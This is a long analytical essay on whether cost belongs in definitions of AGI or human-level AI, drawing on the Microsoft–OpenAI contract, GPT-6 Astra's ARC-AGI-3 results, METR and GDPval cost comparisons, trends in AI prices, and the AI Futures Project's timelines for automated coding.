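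The companies don't seem to have confirmed the sum publicly. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and the companies' statements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 don't mention a profit target. Testimony at the Musk trial makes the sum more plausible. GeekWire reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed those figures. A threshold near $100 billion would have let Microsoft collect most or all of that return before losing its rights. But the testimony was about Microsoft's expected return, not the contract's definition of AGI.

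In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could previously make that decision, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement. The companies' revenue-sharing arrangement was to last until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI didn't publish the standard the panel would apply, so we can't tell whether it included a price or a profit.

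Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly in February 2026 that the contractual definition was unchanged, again without giving it. This is puzzling if the definition was still the one The Information had reported. GeekWire notes that the 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so there was no longer a maximum profit for Microsoft to reach. The companies may have kept the dollar figure anyway, or already dropped the profit test.

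Two months later the question lost its legal importance. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032, as the companies had agreed in October, but it would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't use the term AGI. Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone, and the new terms support this conclusion, because the payments and the licence now end on fixed dates.

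### What a profit test adds to cost

A profit test depends on the cost of running the AI, but also on how much customers want the work done and how much competition the seller faces:

profit = (price − running cost) × tasks sold − fixed costs

Suppose an AI does a task for $10 that a person does for $100, and customers buy a billion of these tasks a year. A seller with no rivals might charge $90. Ignoring fixed costs, it would make a profit of $80 billion a year and reach a total of $100 billion in 15 months. If rivals with similar systems forced the price down to $12, it would make $2 billion a year and need 50 years. If customers wanted only ten million tasks a year, even a seller with no rivals, charging $90, would need 125 years.

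The AI has the same ability and running cost in all three cases. Competition lowers the price employers pay, which helps the AI meet a price condition but delays the developer's profit. If a developer gave its AI away, the AI could replace most workers without ever passing a profit test.

The profit test can also be too easy to pass. The iPhone, an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, has earned far more than most companies ever will, but it can't do anyone's job. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has described a search engine as AGI. It also asks what it would mean for AGI to "generate" a profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value. A company's profit depends on its sales staff, brand and contracts as well as its technology.

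If The Information's wording is right, OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the $100 billion. OpenAI wouldn't have had to earn it first, but someone would have had to forecast prices, demand and competition. Even so, the test made some sense as a contract term. It kept Microsoft's rights in place until OpenAI's technology could at least repay the investors, and "$100 billion" is easier to argue about in court than "most economically valuable work". The test was meant to settle who got paid, and it is a poor guide to what an AI can do.

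### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

In his fullest statement, quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman said that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, links the claim to the Charter's definition. But Business Standard notes that OpenAI didn't formally make the claim in its launch materials. In the remarks quoted in these reports, Brockman doesn't compare Astra's cost with a worker's.

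Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes a further exchange in which a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept. If the account is accurate, he knew that the claim had no contractual effect. A year earlier, the same claim from OpenAI might have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

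Other OpenAI executives had recently been more cautious. According to Huxiu, Altman said about a week before the launch that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, estimated that it was 80% of the way there.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition and had a financial interest in the claim. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, another 400,000 were on the way, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. According to Business Standard, Huang had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived,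 so by his own account its arrival did not depend on Astra.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of such claims, responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, reports his response but argues that critics also shift their standards. It notes that Marcus helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which seem to describe superintelligence more than AGI.

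Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors were unimpressed. If Astra could do most paid work for less than people charge, we might expect the stock market to react strongly. The lack of a strong reaction is weak evidence that investors didn't believe Astra could do this, but share prices may already have reflected their expectations of AI.

### Two scores for one model

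The most prominent evidence for the claim was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. ARC Prize scores the games by comparing an AI's moves with a typical human player's. It tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need for the next move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

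| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

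Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

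It is less clear which harness gives a better comparison with people. Business Standard likens the Provider Adapter to a person's memory of what they were thinking one move ago, which would mean that the Standard harness puts the model at a disadvantage. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Live Science says rival developers cannot access the adapter, but The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call when running OpenAI's model.

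With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median includes only people who finished the level, so Astra was competing with the more successful players. (This was the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%.)

Before it released the games, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because even an AI that solved a game might need much more exploration. It found instead that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Astra wrote itself notes in a compact, algebra-like shorthand to record the positions of objects and plan several moves ahead.

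### Why more thinking cost less

Higher scores from o3-preview had cost much more, but Astra's cost mostly fell as it reasoned more. With the Standard harness, Astra cost 48% less at maximum reasoning effort than with none. With the Provider Adapter, it cost 26% less.

ARC Prize doesn't explain the pattern, but the way the games work suggests a reason. The total cost is roughly the number of moves times the cost per move. More reasoning makes each move more expensive but can prevent many wasted moves. An AI that never solves a level keeps running up costs until ARC Prize cuts it off at five times the median human's number of moves.

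An AI that spends more on each move can cost less overall. If the median human finishes a level in 50 moves, an AI that does little reasoning might spend ten cents a move and still not have finished at the 250-move cut-off, for a total of $25. One that reasons more might spend 40 cents a move, work out the rules early and finish in 40 moves, for a total of $16.

The cut-off could also explain why the bill didn't fall steadily with the Standard harness. At low effort, Astra scored half as much as it did with no reasoning effort and cost about $11,600 less. An AI that gets stuck on an early level incurs no cost for moves on later levels, so a low bill can be a sign of failure.

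Memory probably explains much of the difference between the two harnesses. A model that loses its hidden reasoning after every move may have to work out the same things again. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, and the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

### What the games cost people

Across the 55 games, the 62.7% run cost about $475 per game and the 99.9% run about $342. The human testers cost $17.78 or $20.56 per game, depending on whether they received $115 or $140 for the session.

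| | Cost per game | Price gap at $17.78 | Price gap at $20.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness, 62.7% | $475 | 27 | 23 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter, 99.9% | $342 | 19 | 17 |

These figures assume that people complete every game they try, which they don't. *ARC-AGI-3* reports only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. If the testers completed half their games, each completed game would have cost about $31, and the price gap for the 99.9% run would be a factor of 11. If they completed only two in ten, the reported minimum, each completed game would have cost $69, and the gap would still be a factor of about five.

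The testers' pay isn't a market wage for playing these games, either. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, which would cost $13.50 at the $100 an hour that AI Impacts uses for human earnings. Astra's $342 would pay for almost three and a half hours at the same rate.

ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by a person's brain is a closer equivalent to the cost of an AI than the fee paid for the person's time. It estimates that the brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, which would make Astra about half a million times as expensive as a person. But this compares a tiny part of the cost of a person with OpenAI's full price, which has to help pay for chips, buildings, staff and research as well as electricity. Comparing energy use would require knowing how much electricity Astra consumed. An employer would care about wages, so the gap of roughly 17 to 27 times is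 more useful to them.

### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI had arrived. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent how complex and open-ended the real world is. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

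None of these reasons for rejecting the claim is about cost, though ARC Prize published the bill for Astra and the testers' pay in the same post. The foundation's definition of AGI covers *any* skill that a human can acquire, and a set of small games couldn't have shown that Astra met it even if each game had cost 50 cents.

The number of moves can't be the main reason either, since ARC Prize accepts that Astra passed human parity on its measure of action efficiency. The weaker result with the Standard harness may have counted against Astra, because the foundation thinks AGI should manage without the adapter. But that doubt is about what the model can do on its own, which doesn't depend on the price of running it.

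### Which versions of the claim survive

| Test | Does Astra pass? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level at any cost | Not shown | The games test a narrow range of abilities |
| Action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes with the Provider Adapter, no with the Standard harness | Fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, against a score of 62.7% |
| Human-level at human cost | No on these games | 17 to 27 times what the testers cost |
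| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | No evidence covers most paid work |
| The reported profit test | Not shown | Nobody has shown that Astra could generate $100 billion in profit |

The Charter is the most important standard for Brockman's claim because it is his own company's. OpenAI's most relevant published results come from tests of computer work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

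These scores show that Astra can do a good deal of office work on its own but often fails. They don't show whether it outperforms people, because a score of 41% could be better or worse than an office worker's. They also don't cover nursing, building or cooking, which people pay for too. Fortune's paraphrase limits OpenAI's definition to "cognitive tasks", but the Charter has no such limit.

Independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had mixed results. Live Science reports that Astra did significantly worse than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The Next Web puts the gap at about 80 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means Sol would win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra also did worse on banking support and scientific programming, but better on longer pieces of knowledge work.

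Astra also costs more to use than Sol. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token, and Artificial Analysis found that it cost about 75% more per task at maximum effort on its general index. A cost condition would therefore make Brockman's claim harder to defend, but the claim is already unproven under the Charter's wording, which doesn't mention price. Huang's claim is harder to assess because, without a definition, we can't say what evidence would count against it.

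Cost does change the answer on the games themselves, though perhaps not for long. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, reached human action efficiency in September 2026 at about 19 times the lower human price, which was the testers' $17.78 per game. If the price of the same performance fell fivefold a year, it would match the testers' price in about 1.8 years, around the middle of 2028. If it fell tenfold a year, it would do so by the end of 2027.

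## What AI agents cost against paid workers

GPT-6 Astra cost far more than the human testers on ARC Prize's games, but employers don't hire people to play those games. For paid work, a cost condition affects whether AI counts as human-level only if AI costs more than a worker for some of the jobs it can do.

Finding such jobs requires more than a list of prices. An AI that fails half the time wastes money on its failures, and someone has to check which attempts succeeded.

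### A break-even rule

Suppose a firm gives a job to an AI first. It pays the running cost *c*, then pays someone *v* to check the result. The AI succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, a worker does the whole job from scratch for the usual wage bill, *W*. On average the firm pays:

c + v + (1 − p)W

Going straight to the worker costs *W*, so the AI is cheaper when:

c + v < pW

In other words, running and checking the AI has to cost less than the wages it saves on average.

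Suppose a two-hour job pays $100 an hour, so *W* is $200, and checking an attempt takes 18 minutes and costs $30. A cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. On average, it saves $20 in wages but costs $31 to run and check, so the firm pays $211 instead of $200. Even if the model were free, the firm would lose money, because checking alone costs more than the $20 saved.

An expensive model costs $60 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. On average, it saves $160 of the worker's $200 wage and costs $90 to run and check, so the firm pays $130 per task. Only this model is worth using, even though it costs 60 times as much to run as the cheap one. Comparing running costs alone would be misleading here, since the cheap model costs half a percent of the worker's wage.

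The rule can understate an agent's cost when the checker misses a failure, since an undetected mistake in a tax return could cost much more than the accountant's fee. It can overstate the cost when a failed attempt is still useful, such as a nearly correct draft that a worker might be able to fix in ten minutes.

### METR's time horizon

AI agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled human needs, not how long the AI takes. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays professionals to attempt most of them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. An agent's 50% time horizon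 is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

At an agent's 50% horizon, the success rate *p* is one half, so running and checking the agent must cost less than half the wage bill to save money. On longer jobs, the limit depends on how quickly the success rate falls. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, its success rate halves with every two hours added to the job.

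| Length of job | Wage bill at $100 an hour | Success rate | Most the firm should pay to run and check the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | 71% | $71 |
| 2 hours | $200 | 50% | $100 |
| 4 hours | $400 | 25% | $100 |
| 8 hours | $800 | 6% | $50 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | 0.4% | $6 |

On the 16-hour job, $6 would pay for less than four minutes of checking. For the employer, there isn't much difference between an agent that is too expensive for this job and one that can't do it.

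Real agents' success rates vary more from task to task than this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks the agent does reliably could give it only those, where *p* is close to 1. Retrying the tasks it always fails would only increase the cost.

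The horizon is also only a rough guide to ordinary jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found agents do worse on messier work. The people METR pays have little background on each task, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the company's software would often finish sooner, which lowers *W* and makes the agent harder to justify.

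### Are agents getting more expensive at the limit of their ability?

An agent's horizon depends partly on how much its operator is willing to spend. Horizons could therefore be growing because developers spend more on each task, and reaching the longest ones might cost more than paying a human to do the same work.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the number of hours the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.1 had a two-hour horizon, so if a two-hour task cost $20, its hourly cost would be $10. Ord argues there is moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. If so, the leading agents would show what is possible but not what is practical, and a cost condition would exclude more and more of what they can do.

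*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons the cost of an AI task might rise. The AI may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be getting more expensive relative to a person. Only the second makes it harder for AI to meet a cost condition.

Redwood Research compared AI and human costs in METR's data and reached the opposite conclusion to Ord's. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50% horizon hadn't increased across successive frontier models. Among the tasks that the models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks. Even when Redwood capped the AI's spending on each task at one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon kept doubling about every three months.

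On a two-hour job at $100 an hour, that cap is $6.25. If the agent succeeds half the time, the firm could spend almost $94 on checking, or 56 minutes of someone's time at the same wage, before the agent stopped being worthwhile.

The capped trend is the strongest evidence. If agents had lengthened their horizons mainly by outspending people, such a low cap should have slowed the trend a great deal. The result for completed tasks is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what the failed tasks would have cost to finish. Both results come from METR's tasks, so they may not hold for other kinds of work.

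The choice of budget may also explain part of the disagreement, because each extra dollar usually improves performance less. Suppose a model reaches a horizon of 100 minutes when it spends $5 a task, and 120 minutes when it spends $50. Its hourly cost rises from $3 to $25. Someone who measures models at their best performance will therefore find much higher hourly costs than someone who stops raising the budget when performance begins to level off.

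METR (2026) describes two ways of summarising such a model, which correspond roughly to the two meanings of human-level AI. One is to report its score at a high level of spending, but this gives no definite answer if the score keeps rising as spending increases. The other is to fix a score and report the cost of reaching it, which is finite only if the model can reach that score.

### Small budgets and large ones

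In another note from July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares agents with people in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR made this comparison using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then ran six agents on the program that held the record in March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds.

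The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. METR assumed that human labour cost $2,500 per 1% improvement, so $3,000 buys a 1.2% improvement, which cuts training time by about one second. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer.

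Whether the best agent works at human cost depends on the size of the job. A firm would do better to use the agent for a 1% improvement, but to spend about $10,000 on people for a 4% improvement.

Making the agents cheaper wouldn't change this result much, so it is weaker support for a cost condition than it appears. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would make runs significantly cheaper. But it doesn't expect the savings to change the expenditure horizons dramatically, and thinks they are unlikely to increase the largest improvement the agents found. METR suggests that agents may be limited to certain types of improvement. They would then find the easy ones quickly and run out, so running an agent twice needn't double the gain. An agent with that limit would fall short on the larger job whatever its budget, so a definition of human-level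 AI would exclude it even without a cost condition.

METR calls its estimates of human effort highly uncertain, and it doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on this contest. It also tested agents working alone, and a person with an AI assistant might well beat both the agents and the people. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the expenditure horizon will no longer exist, and METR says many definitions would then count AI research as automated.

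### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) compares industry experts and leading models on quality, speed and cost across a wider range of paid work. The public set has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. The paper prices the human's work by multiplying the time an expert took by the median hourly wage in that occupation.

When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, it said leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts. That comparison included only the model's running time and the price of its tokens, not the time people spend supervising the model, revising its output and fitting it into the rest of their work.

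The cost of reviewing and redoing an AI's work can cancel most of the saving. Suppose a task costs $400 when an expert does it and $4 when an AI does it. An expert needs an hour to review each of the AI's attempts, at $60, and half of them are acceptable. For each task, the firm pays $4 for the AI, $60 for the review and an average of $200 for redoing failures. The total is $264, a saving of about a third. If only 15% of the attempts were acceptable, the AI would save an average of $60 in wages per task, which is less than the $64 spent on the AI and the review. The firm would lose money even though the AI costs 1% as much as the expert.

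*Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) uses the same 220 tasks, and its data come closer to the real cost of supervision. It includes records of experts working with AI help as well as without it. The time recorded for experts with AI help includes writing instructions, monitoring the AI, waiting for it, and reviewing and correcting its output. The study treats the comparison with these experts as secondary because the result depends on which AI they used, but it is probably the more useful comparison for an employer who means to keep the expert.

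Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. In *Remote Labor Index*, they reported that the best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. At that success rate, a firm with a $600 project shouldn't spend more than $15 on running the agent and checking its work. At $100 an hour, nine minutes of checking would use up the $15, so even a free agent would hardly have been worth trying. The result dates from October 2025, so we can't infer from it how today's agents would do.

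Ability was also a problem in a test of newer models. *Our latest work*, the publications page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises a report from 17 November 2026 in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

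In all of these tests, today's agents would fall short of human-level AI even if the definition considered only capability, and adding a price would rarely change the answer. The most likely exceptions are jobs where the AI usually succeeds but a person needs almost as long to check the work as to do it. As with the lawyer who checks a machine's contracts, the AI then fails on price if checking counts as a cost, or on ability if checking counts as help.

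### How fast prices are falling

If AI starts doing some jobs at a higher price than humans, the cost condition will exclude it until its price falls far enough. The formula in the discussion of o3 gives the length of this delay for any rate of price decline, but published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900 times, median about 50 |
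| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for ability | About 1.7 times |
| Zhu | Price per completed task, adjusted for ability | No fall established |

Epoch AI measured how fast the token price of matching an earlier model's score fell on six benchmarks. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were all recent, and Epoch warned that they might not last.

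The price per token is a poor measure of what a job costs if newer models use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT research group FutureTech, therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and finds that the price of a given level of ability fell by closer to tenfold a year than a thousandfold. Over the same period, testing the best models of the day became more expensive. Both can happen because developers can spend more to reach a new level of ability while the price of last year's level falls.

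These studies follow the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark results and estimated that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

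The choice of months affects this result. February and September 2025 account for half the decline, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. If the calculation starts one month later, the yearly fall is 35% instead of 40%. If it ends one month later, in August 2026, the yearly fall is 52%, but Zhu collected that month's prices differently and no longer includes them in his main result.

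For a cost condition, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token. The paper's August 2026 version included a result on the price of completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew it in November because the data didn't establish it. His three estimates now conflict.

| Period | Yearly change in price per completed task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
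| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

(The percentages convert Zhu's logarithmic rates. The three estimates also use different statistical methods.)

The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His results therefore aren't evidence that completed work has stopped getting cheaper. Zhu says he also can't use his data to test another Epoch report's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that report used.

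Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) applies these trends to Ord's concern about running costs. Epoch AI agrees that the first models to do a hard new task may be expensive to run, but doubts that the task will stay expensive for long. It roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, if an AI first builds the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000, the same work would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Even $50,000 might not be too expensive, depending on what programmers would charge for the same work.

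Epoch gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that result, and the cost had fallen about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Since token use fell almost ninefold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, so judging by token prices alone would have given the wrong trend.

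Epoch also gives reasons the decline might slow. Companies often make AI cheaper by training a small model to imitate a large one, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. There is probably also a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. At that rate, better hardware alone would take almost six years to close a tenfold price gap.

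Demand could instead raise prices. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing capacity was likely if current trends continued, especially for agents that have to keep long records of their work in memory. Access to the best models would then cost more, while everyday users moved to smaller ones that would soon match today's best. However, Epoch estimated in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. In a shortage, a cost condition would mostly exclude the newest abilities, because companies would bid against each other for the few models that had them.

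## Forecasts with and without a price in the milestone

Some forecasts limit how much computation an AI may use. One of them, from the AI Futures Project, estimates how long that limit delays the milestone. The research group is best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) cover the first step in that scenario, which they call a "superhuman coder". This AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being "much faster and cheaper". The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computation. The agents must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

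For example, a company with 500 engineers that spends $10 billion a year on computation may spend $500 million of that on the AI, which has to provide 15,000 agents to count as a superhuman coder. Each agent works 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so together they do the work of 450,000 such engineers, at about $1,100 per engineer per year. An AI that did the same work for an engineer's salary would be human-level at human cost, but far too expensive to be a superhuman coder.

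The condition makes sense because Lifland and Jurkovic want to predict when AI will speed up AI research. A single agent that took up a whole data centre wouldn't do that, however well it wrote code. But a limit set as a share of computation gets looser as the company grows. If the company in the example doubled its computing budget without hiring anyone, the AI could cost twice as much and still qualify.

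### How many months the condition adds

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They estimate when AI will score about as well as the best human, then list what it would still lack. They and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimate how many months each gap would take to close if AI kept progressing at its 2024 rate.

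| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| **Cost and speed** | **6.9** | **6** | **13.5** |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Cost and speed make up roughly 16% to 18% of each column's total. The share is approximate because the sum of several medians isn't generally the median of the sum. The forecasters were very unsure of their estimates for cost and speed, with 80% ranges of 1 to 48 months for Lifland, 1 to 36 for Jurkovic and 4.5 to 36 for FutureSearch.

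This gap could take less calendar time because it comes near the end of the list, when Lifland and Jurkovic expect AI to be speeding up research. If progress were twice as fast as in 2024, Lifland's 6.9-month gap would take about three and a half months.

These figures for the cost-and-speed gap measure the further wait until the AI is much cheaper and faster than a person. The rules for RE-Bench already forbid the AI to use more computation than a human's wages would buy, and the next milestones require it to work "at the same cost and speed as humans". The earlier rows therefore combine any wait for the price to fall to the human level with the wait for ability, so the figures do not show the delay between human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost.

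Jurkovic's reasoning doesn't quite fit this order. He guessed that the first systems with the necessary ability would be prohibitively expensive, and that their cost would have to fall 10- to 100-fold before they cost less than an engineer. He inferred from model prices that costs fall tenfold a year, so this would take one to two years. But he also thought developers might keep operating costs low all along, in which case the first capable system would already be cheap. His range of 1 to 36 months allows for both possibilities.

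### Where the estimate comes from

Lifland first estimated how long a 30-fold fall in cost would take. Epoch AI's price data suggested a median decline of 50-fold a year, while one comparison of two models on RE-Bench suggested 1,000-fold. He considered rates from tenfold to 10,000-fold a year, which gave a wait of 1.5 years at the slowest rate and about four months at the fastest. He then widened the range twice, to 0.1 to 4 years, to allow for uncertainty, partly about whether speed would improve along with cost.

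In the forecast, the median of each such gap is the geometric mean of the ends of its range, so the 6.9 months is √(1 × 48). If Lifland had chosen two months as the lower end, the median would have been 9.8 months. So the decimal place shouldn't give anyone much confidence in the number.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction. Lifland had treated the target as 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, when the definition sets the number of copies and their speed. Speed is worth more than extra copies, because a task that one agent finishes in a day may take 30 agents much longer than a thirtieth of a day if they have to wait for each other. The correction assumes that a speed-up is worth its square in extra workers:

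required increase in labour = 30 copies × 30² for speed = 27,000

This would take 0.7 years at the rate implied by the RE-Bench data and 1.9 years at the rate implied by Epoch AI's data. The corrected wait is therefore about 9 to 22 months, compared with the original 6.9.

The definition gives no reason for setting both factors at 30. If they were 10, the required increase would be 1,000-fold, and the same two rates would give waits of 6 and 15 months. Much of the delay therefore depends on how large an advantage over humans the forecasters chose to require.

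Their other method, which extends the trend in METR's time horizons, adds only four months for cost and speed, with a range of 0.5 to 30. AI agents in METR's tests were already perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average, and roughly five times faster, so they needed less improvement. FutureSearch expected most of the gaps to take longer to close. Its account, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, describes the goal as doing all this coding "at reasonable cost", a much vaguer condition than 5% of a company's computation.

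### The automated coder

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had a new main milestone, the "automated coder". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Working alone, the AI must be as productive as the human coders would be without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computation.

So the cost condition remains, but it is far weaker. In the example, the company could now spend $500 million replacing 500 engineers, or $1 million each, which is about 900 times as much per unit of work as before. That may be more than many of those engineers earn. Whether an automated coder is as cheap as a person therefore depends on how much computation the company has for each engineer.

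AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This description includes no budget, but a company making that choice would have to consider what the AI costs to run.

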